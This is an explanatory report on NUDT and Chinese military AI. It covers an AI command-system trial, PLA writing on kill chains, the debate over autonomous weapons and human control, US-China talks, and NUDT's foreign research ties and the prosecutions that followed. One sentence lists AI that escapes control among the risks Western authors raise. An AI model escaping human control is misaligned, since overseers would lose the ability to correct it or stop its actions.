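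CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes the test, a simulated beach landing in which the researchers compared the system with five military experts with an average of 12 years' service and experience in amphibious warfare research. With the AI, the command team completed its decision cycle 43 per cent faster. Under simulated jamming, the system recalled vital information with more than 90 per cent accuracy, which the experts could not match.

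The press accounts differ on what the first figure means. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. CW Pakistan reports that people working with the AI were faster than before, which is a more modest claim and fits a support tool better. Even on that reading, a ten-minute decision could take 5.7 minutes if 43 per cent is the time saved, or about 7 minutes if it is the increase in speed.

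The recall figure is easier to believe, since computers remember more reliably than people under pressure. But good recall is not the same as good judgement, and if a battle produces 20 vital facts and the system recalls 18, the outcome may depend on the other two. Neither result shows whether the decisions were better, and a test of five experts in one scenario is too small to reveal much about commanders in general. The headline's "deploys" is also too strong, because a simulation doesn't show that units rely on the software in the field, even if it is already built into a command system.

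The method needs no secret technology. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* identified Meta's Llama, which anyone could download, as a favourite starting point for Chinese military developers. The best freely available models now come from China, so a group like Huang's can get a capable one without an American supplier. Running it on a large scale still takes chips, which US rules restrict.

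### Learning from Project Maven

Chinese interest in these systems owes a good deal to the United States. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first task was to train software to find people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts could not watch all the footage. Later that year Long Kun and Zhu Qichao published an analysis in NUDT's *National Defense Technology* of the concept, characteristics and impact of "algorithmic warfare".

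The term came from the Pentagon, but Long and Zhu treated it as an idea with consequences well beyond one American project. Maven made a good case study because it started with a narrow job that the technology of the time could do. But it could also mislead a Chinese reader, because the American team had years of real drone footage to learn from, while the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, has far less combat data of its own. This may be why PLA authors complain about data so often.

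### How typical are these views?

Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals, along with newspaper pieces and officers' statements. The main theme was the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. NUDT's authors share this focus. Zhou Xiaoli, for instance, writes that a battlefield information network is the foundation of the kill chain. Officers in combat brigades and provincial commands write with much the same enthusiasm.

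The study also lists risks that these authors seldom discuss but Western authors routinely raise: AI that escapes control, escalation, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. PLA researchers may not take these risks seriously, but the choice of sources may explain part of the difference, since engineering papers on radar or drone formations rarely discuss escalation in any country. Wang and colleagues warn that journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice.

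A New York Times review gives a rather different impression. Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried about nuclear war, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to retaliate, and the researchers fear that AI will help American forces find the missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science estimated that the United States may become able to cut its nuclear decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

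The two reviews can both be right. The scholars Buckley reviewed fear what American AI could do to China, while the RAND sample does not cover what China's own AI might trigger. Armed forces everywhere find it easier to write about the dangers of an adversary's AI than about those of their own. Yuan (2026) covers both sides of the problem, including China's interest in AI for nuclear command and the risks of using it there.

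NUDT's authors are close to the official line on human control. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from the paper writing more about AI. Its articles on the subject grew from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share that made this point rose only from roughly 5 to 6 per cent.

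Lim takes the repetition as evidence that the institution is committed, whatever its officers privately believe. But Xi has removed most of the PLA's top commanders, and Lim argues that the turn to AI comes partly from a hope that machines can make up for people Xi does not trust. PLA Daily has also printed more ambitious ideas. Wang and colleagues quote two officers from an air defence brigade who described a system that would assign strike tasks and complete the kill chain autonomously.

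### Limits on autonomous weapons

NUDT's work on arms control deals mainly with lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human orders. Governments have debated them for years in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Long Kun, Zhu's co-author on algorithmic warfare, and Xu Nengwu, another NUDT scholar, surveyed that debate in 国际安全研究, a journal of international security, in 2019. Their second article, published in 国际展望 in 2020, discusses the obstacles to an agreement and possible ways to overcome them, and advises Beijing on how China should take part.

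Much of the debate is about how to define autonomous weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper listed five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control through the whole task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. A ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would not cover one with an off switch.

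The meaning of human control is just as contested. A person may have to approve every attack, may only watch and step in when something looks wrong, or may set the area and type of target in advance and then leave the machine to work. PLA Daily uses the English-language terms for these arrangements, human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. All three leave a human with some responsibility, but they differ greatly in how much thought a person can give to an attack before it kills someone.

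According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by NUDT researchers. The reported missions included reconnaissance of several targets at once, which requires no decision to kill. If the same operator had to approve one attack per drone and spent only ten seconds on each, 200 approvals would take more than half an hour. At that scale, a human can supervise a group or set its limits but cannot consider each target. A rule that "humans decide" therefore means little unless it specifies what they decide and how much time they have.

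### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American specialists have discussed such rules unofficially since 2019, in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The dialogue is Track II, meaning that participants speak as experts and cannot bind their governments, though the governments usually know about it. Organisers of such talks often don't publish full lists of participants, so whether NUDT scholars took part has to be established person by person. Zhu and Long write on the same subjects, but that is not evidence that either attended.

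Exchanges of this kind continue. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), an American and a Chinese author each propose steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dangers missing from PLA journals would make good topics for official or unofficial talks. American participants could then learn whether Chinese officers have ignored these dangers or just don't publish on them.

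Official talks have moved more slowly. Diplomats and White House officials led the delegations at the first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks, and the two met again in Shenzhen in November. Their agreement to talk does not limit any weapon, and the usefulness of the talks will depend largely on whether the two militaries send people who know how their systems work.

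### Can weapons builders argue for restraint?

On 11 March 2026 China's defence ministry called for military AI to stay under human control and warned against relying on it too much in decisions to kill. It was answering a question about American use of AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. Morris and colleagues call the ministry's criticism hypocritical, because the PLA is itself building AI for war and will almost certainly use it. The same charge could be made against NUDT, where some scholars write about limits and others test drone swarms.

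The usual reply is that people who build such systems know best how they fail. An arms control lawyer may not know that a target recogniser trained on clean images can make mistakes in bad weather, or how little an operator can check in ten seconds. A 1958 meeting in Geneva is a good precedent. American, Soviet and other scientists, some of whom had worked on nuclear weapons, met there to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, which raised technical questions that diplomats could not have settled alone.

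A state can benefit from a rule that binds its rivals as well as itself, so hypocrisy is also a weak objection to a proposal. The more serious worry is that weapons builders will favour limits that leave their own projects alone. A proposal from NUDT would deserve more trust if it ruled out something the PLA wanted, which China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons does not do. One such proposal would be a minimum time for a human to review each target, with records that another country could check, because it would slow down the kill chain that most PLA authors want to speed up.

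## Research ties abroad and the response to them

NUDT has sent researchers to foreign universities for many years, mostly in the United States and allied countries. Until about 2018, few hosts treated these visitors differently from other Chinese scholars. Since then, journalists and think tanks have counted the ties, and the United States has prosecuted three people linked to the university but dropped two of the cases. Canada and the United States have also named NUDT in their rules on research funding.

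### Counting the visitors

*Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018) brought the subject wide attention. Alex Joske, then an analyst at ASPI, took the title from a saying that PLA Daily uses for gathering expertise abroad and applying it at home. He estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007, not counting medical staff. About half were doctoral students, and the rest were visiting scholars who stayed for up to a year.

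Joske had no register of these visitors to work from and reached the total in steps. People's Daily had said in 2013 that NUDT alone had sent 1,600 scientists abroad "in recent years". Joske took that to mean since 2007, which gives about 230 a year and comfortably more than 2,000 by 2018. NUDT also accounted for about 80 per cent of the papers that PLA scientists wrote with foreign colleagues. If it accounted for 80 per cent of the visitors too, the PLA's total was at least

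2,000 ÷ 0.8 = 2,500

The phrase "in recent years" makes Joske's estimate less certain. Another 2013 article, in PLA Daily, gave a figure of just over 600, though this may leave out short visits. NUDT sent about 100 doctoral students abroad in 2016, and an equal number of short-term visitors would bring the yearly total to 200, close to Joske's estimate. Joske also had a second set of data that supported the total, but kept it secret so that nobody in China would remove it from the internet.

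To count the joint papers, Joske searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for 16 PLA institutions and aliases. The yearly counts from 2006 to 2017 add up to about 4,760 papers. Joske then used each country's share of the papers to estimate its share of the visitors. British authors appeared on 21 per cent of the papers, for example, which gives 525 visitors. Joske estimated that Britain and the United States each received about 500 visitors, Australia and Canada about 300 each, and Germany and Singapore more than 100 each. The country figures are rougher than the total number of visitors, because a paper with British and American authors counts for both countries and some visitors publish much more than others.

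Most visitors seem to have been open about where they worked. Joske found two dozen new cases of people who were not, at least 17 of whom went to Australia. Engineers from the Rocket Force's university, for instance, claimed to come from the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology", which appears to exist only on paper. The cases Joske describes in detail involve PLA schools other than NUDT. People from NUDT once used its old name, Changsha Institute of Technology, but appear to have stopped. A later NUDT guide told students applying abroad that they could leave military and political courses off their academic records.

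### Graphene in Manchester

One NUDT student visited the University of Manchester, where Andre Geim and Kostya Novoselov had won a Nobel Prize for their work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2018 the student, Geim, Novoselov and others published a paper on Josephson junctions, devices in which a current crosses a gap between two superconductors without resistance. The gap in their junctions was a strip of graphene about a micrometre long. This is basic physics, far from use in a weapon. Joske noticed that the paper listed US Air Force and Navy grants among its funding, so the US military had helped to pay for an experiment by a Chinese military researcher.

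The student's later work is harder to call basic research. Times Higher Education's *Scientists urged to rethink China links* reported Joske's finding that a Chinese doctoral student who had worked on graphene at Manchester, apparently the same person, was now a researcher at NUDT. A Chinese newspaper reported that the researcher aimed to apply graphene in fields such as military AI and electromagnetic shielding. A Manchester spokesman replied that the university followed all legislation and government rules when handling overseas applications. That was probably true, but he did not address whether the university had known who employed the student or whether knowing would have mattered.

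The University of New South Wales in Sydney gave a bolder answer. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Brian Boyle, wrote that fears for its intellectual property or security were "entirely unfounded". The university had published more with PLA scientists than any other university in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its partners included Yang Xuejun, the supercomputer designer who was then NUDT's president. One of its professors had worked with PLA scientists on Australian government grants worth A$2.3 million.

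### Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, had written three papers with NUDT-affiliated researchers in 2018. The story, which The Irish Times ran as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*, didn't name the papers, but its descriptions of two of them match publicly available papers.

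*Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (2018), by Yi, Zhu and colleagues, describes a way to work out the lighting around a person from a photograph of their face. Skin is slightly oily, so lamps and windows leave highlights on it. A neural network separates these highlights from the rest of the face. Other software estimates the shape of the face and traces each highlight back to the direction the light came from. A last step sharpens the result, because skin blurs reflections. The stated purpose was to make virtual hats and sunglasses look realistic in selfies. Two of the four authors listed affiliations with both NUDT and Simon Fraser University in Canada.

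The other paper, *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018), describes a machine-reading program that answers questions about a passage of text and declines when the passage doesn't contain the answer. One part proposes an answer, and another checks whether the passage supports it. The program scored 74.2 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, a standard test, which was the best result at the time. Four of the paper's six authors worked at NUDT's computer college and two at Microsoft.

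Critics feared that China would use this research for surveillance and censorship. Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that an intelligence agency could use the lighting method to learn about the place where a person of interest had been photographed. Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, said machine reading could help censors. In the AFP story *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* (2019), Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies linked the papers to facial recognition in Xinjiang, where China was holding large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* (Feldstein, 2019) reports that two US senators condemned the partnership.

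Microsoft replied that its researchers did fundamental research with leading scholars from around the world, complied with American and local law, and published the results so that everyone could benefit. Andy Chun, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, told AFP that the authors were showing the whole world how to repeat their work.

Domingos's worry fits the lighting paper better than Legarda's. The method reveals something outside the picture, mainly where the light comes from, but it doesn't identify anyone, so it would be little help in picking out Uyghurs. Kania's point holds for almost any software that handles language, and models that anyone can download are now far better at reading text than the 2018 program. The papers themselves therefore gave NUDT little it couldn't have had anyway. Microsoft's closer contact with NUDT's people may have mattered more. The Financial Times reported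 that the Beijing laboratory also ran "tech clubs" for students at several Chinese universities with military links, including NUDT.

### The European count

In May 2022 a group of European newsrooms, led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and the German non-profit CORRECTIV, published the China Science Investigation. The journalists searched about 350,000 scientific papers from 2000 to early 2022. They found 2,994 papers co-written by researchers at European universities and Chinese military universities, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* (2022). NUDT was involved in 2,210 of them, or 74 per cent, which is close to Joske's 80 per cent. Britain accounted for 1,389 of the 2,994, Germany for 349 and the Netherlands for 288.

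Fewer than 1% of the papers searched had a military co-author, and most of those were probably harmless. But the reporters found some with obvious military or police uses. DW's *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) describes one on tracking groups of people, written with an NUDT researcher who had already won several military awards. An expert who reviewed it said it would take a real effort not to notice the dual use. Another paper, on judging the distance of objects in images, divided opinion because the method could help an army interpret poor images or help outsiders confirm a repressive government's secret sites.

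German law required researchers to decide for themselves whether their project had a military use and, if so, to apply for an export licence before publishing with a partner outside the European Union. Basic research was exempt. One university told DW that it knew of no contract with NUDT, and that it had seen no reason to apply for a licence because the paper in question was basic research. Scientists can write a paper together without a contract, so the lack of one does not rule out joint research.

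Joske told DW that for every couple of papers there might also be a Chinese military officer who had studied at a European university. But he noted in his 2018 report that most of the people the PLA sends abroad appear to be civilian cadres, who belong to the PLA but do technical jobs and don't fight. The distinction between officers and civilian cadres became important in American courts.

### Three American prosecutions

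The US Justice Department brought its cases under the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that it had begun in November 2018.

Yanqing Ye studied at Boston University from October 2017 to April 2019. On 28 January 2020 a grand jury charged her with visa fraud, making false statements, acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, and conspiracy. Ye had named NUDT on her visa form but described her rank as "student" and gave July 2017 as the end of her service. Prosecutors alleged that she was a PLA lieutenant the whole time and took orders from officers at NUDT. Ye admitted holding that rank when agents questioned her at Boston airport, according to the US Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor and Two Chinese Nationals Charged*.

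The *Indictment* filed in the US District Court, District of Massachusetts, alleges that Ye's supervisor at NUDT, a colonel, asked her for a summary of the career of a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School. She allegedly sent it about six hours later, with the professor's CV from the school's website. The *Indictment* also alleges that another NUDT academic wanted a strategy document from a public US Navy site that people in China could no longer open, and that Ye gave a third colleague her Boston University password. None of this involved secret documents, but working for a foreign government without telling the Attorney General can be a crime even when the information is public.

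No court has tested these claims, because Ye was already in China when the grand jury charged her. *Yanqing Ye*, a database entry from the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration, lists the prosecution as pending.

In August 2020 prosecutors charged Lei Guan, a visiting researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with destroying evidence by throwing a broken hard drive into a dumpster near his home. The FBI was investigating whether he had sent sensitive software to NUDT, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Destroying Hard Drive During FBI Investigation*. Guan had studied at NUDT, where one of his advisers was a PLA lieutenant general who had developed computers for the armed forces. Prosecutors later added charges of visa fraud and false statements about his military ties, but never charged him with passing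 on any software.

Guan admitted wearing a uniform during military training at NUDT, which he said lasted about a month, and denied any other tie to the PLA. His supervisor at UCLA, Wotao Yin, told the FBI that Guan had used public data and worked on no government-funded projects. Yin added that Guan's code was the most advanced in the group, so if anyone's code were stolen, it would be Guan's. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) that Guan spent more than eight months in jail. The court dismissed the case on 26 July 2021 at the government's request, according to the US Attorney's Office, Central District of California.

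In July 2020, agents arrested Kaikai Zhao, a doctoral student in machine learning at Indiana University, for visa fraud. He had answered "No" to a question about military service on his visa form. Agents alleged that he had served at NUDT and attended a Chinese air force academy, and had found a photograph of him in air force uniform, according to the US Department of Justice's *Researchers Charged with Visa Fraud After Lying About Their Work*. Prosecutors later added a charge of making a false statement. In July 2021 they asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, meaning they could not bring it again, according to APA Justice's *Kaikai Zhao*. The judge agreed within days, Indiana Public Media (2021) reported.

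The department dropped five similar cases that week, including Guan's and Zhao's. A senior official said the dismissals did not mean the proof had been insufficient, according to a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). The defendants had already spent months in custody or on bail, and visa fraud rarely brings more than a year in prison. The official also claimed success, because more than 1,000 researchers with hidden PLA ties had left the country after the arrests.

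But FBI analysts wrote, in reports that came out in court, that membership in the PLA's civilian service was an unreliable sign that someone was hiding a military tie, and an even weaker sign of technology transfer. The title of an FBI study in Guan's court file, which APA Justice lists, says that the interviews and arrests "Likely Had Minimal Impact" on the threat of technology transfer from Chinese students. The government never showed that Guan or Zhao took anything, and the dismissals ended its chance to do so. They don't prove, however, that the two told the truth on their visa forms.

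### Who gains from joint research?

The best evidence that the PLA gains from research ties abroad comes from its own publications. In 2016, NUDT specialists in graduate education advised students going abroad to give priority to places whose research fits their work in China. A magazine run by China's education ministry wrote that training NUDT students at Cambridge would greatly strengthen the country in defence, communications and navigation. PLA Daily claimed in 2013 that every student the university had sent abroad in recent years had come back on time. These official sources had reasons to exaggerate, but they still show that the university planned the visits to serve military research.

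Defenders of such work reply that the results are public, so China could read them without sending anyone. This argument works well for a published paper but less well for a three-year stay in a laboratory, where a visiting scientist also learns what the paper leaves out, such as which samples failed, how to adjust the equipment and whom to ask for help. The Strategist's *China’s military has one aim in sending its scientists to study* points out that the fields Chinese military scientists study abroad, such as signal processing and remote sensing, are used to guide missiles and find targets.

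The hosts also gained capable researchers, whose salaries China often paid, and if Yin is right, UCLA got better code from Guan than any it could have lost through him. The exchange became much less equal once the visitors went home. A German professor told DW that a former student he remembered as outstanding had taken a job at NUDT and was not allowed to talk about the work. Joske accepts that some cooperation may be worth the risk, citing the Daya Bay neutrino experiment, a multinational physics project that included NUDT.

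Suspicion has also harmed academics. Prosecutors in the China Initiative had brought 12 cases against people at academic institutions by September 2021 and won four convictions, none with evidence of economic espionage. Daniel Olmos, a Californian defence lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised as many as ten Chinese-born academics under scrutiny, and that almost all had lost their jobs or been pressured to leave. Joske had warned in 2018 that if universities failed to treat the PLA differently from the rest of China, all research with China would come under suspicion. A rule based on employers would cover an NUDT lecturer but not a Chinese-born professor with no military tie. Prosecuting individuals for mistakes on forms was a poor way to distinguish between them.

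### Rules and joint work in 2025 and 2026

ASPI launched a tool for making that distinction, the China Defence Universities Tracker, in 2019. It rates institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk. The ratings take account of defence laboratories, military research topics, ties to arms makers, and past espionage or export violations. NUDT was rated very high risk from the start. In 2025 ASPI expanded the tracker to more than 180 entities and put most of it behind a paywall. On its *Help & Support* page, ASPI describes the ratings as an aid to decisions and "not a blacklist". A small university that can't pay for the tool now has to do more of the checking itself, although NUDT's name already makes its defence role clear.

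In January 2024 the Canadian government published a list of about 100 research organizations, most of them Chinese, and NUDT is on it. Federal granting agencies will not fund a project in a sensitive field, such as AI or quantum science, if anyone working on it under the grant is affiliated with a listed organization or receives funding from one. The rule covers only those grants, so a Canadian professor with other funding can still write a paper with an NUDT researcher.

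American rules leave a similar gap. The Entity List restricts what exporters may send to NUDT, but research that scientists intend to publish generally falls outside export controls. Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law also requires the Defense Department to keep a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to research. The list includes NUDT, and the department looks for ties to listed institutions when it reviews research grant applications. Neither list forbids American scientists from writing papers with people at NUDT.

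These measures have had less effect on joint work than their supporters hoped. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, found 1,793 papers that Americans wrote with 45 Chinese defence laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025. They expected a clear drop in the last two years, but saw only a modest one in 2024 and none in the first half of 2025. Papers take a long time to appear, so some of the papers may come from projects that began before the measures took effect.

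Stoff and colleagues also link the papers to $943.5 million in federal grants and call that an underestimate. But the figure may overstate the cost of the joint work, because it includes everything else the same grants paid for. Only 313 of the papers credited federal money, so the total works out at about $3 million per paper. Stoff and colleagues urge Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to people who work with certain Chinese institutions.

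Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) counts more than 1,500 British papers a year co-written with PLA-linked institutes through 2024, and recommends that British organisations stop such work in science and engineering. Strider sells security intelligence, so it stands to gain if the problem looks large. Its yearly figure exceeds the China Science Investigation's total for Britain over 22 years, so it must use a much wider definition of a military link.

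Neither study counts NUDT separately, so neither shows whether NUDT's foreign ties have shrunk. The four laboratories with the most American co-authors in Stoff and colleagues' data belong to other institutions, three of them universities outside the PLA. Only two of the 45 laboratories have the word "defence" in any English version of their names. A foreign scientist who wants to avoid the Chinese military can easily recognise NUDT, but could work with most of these laboratories without realising that they are defence laboratories.
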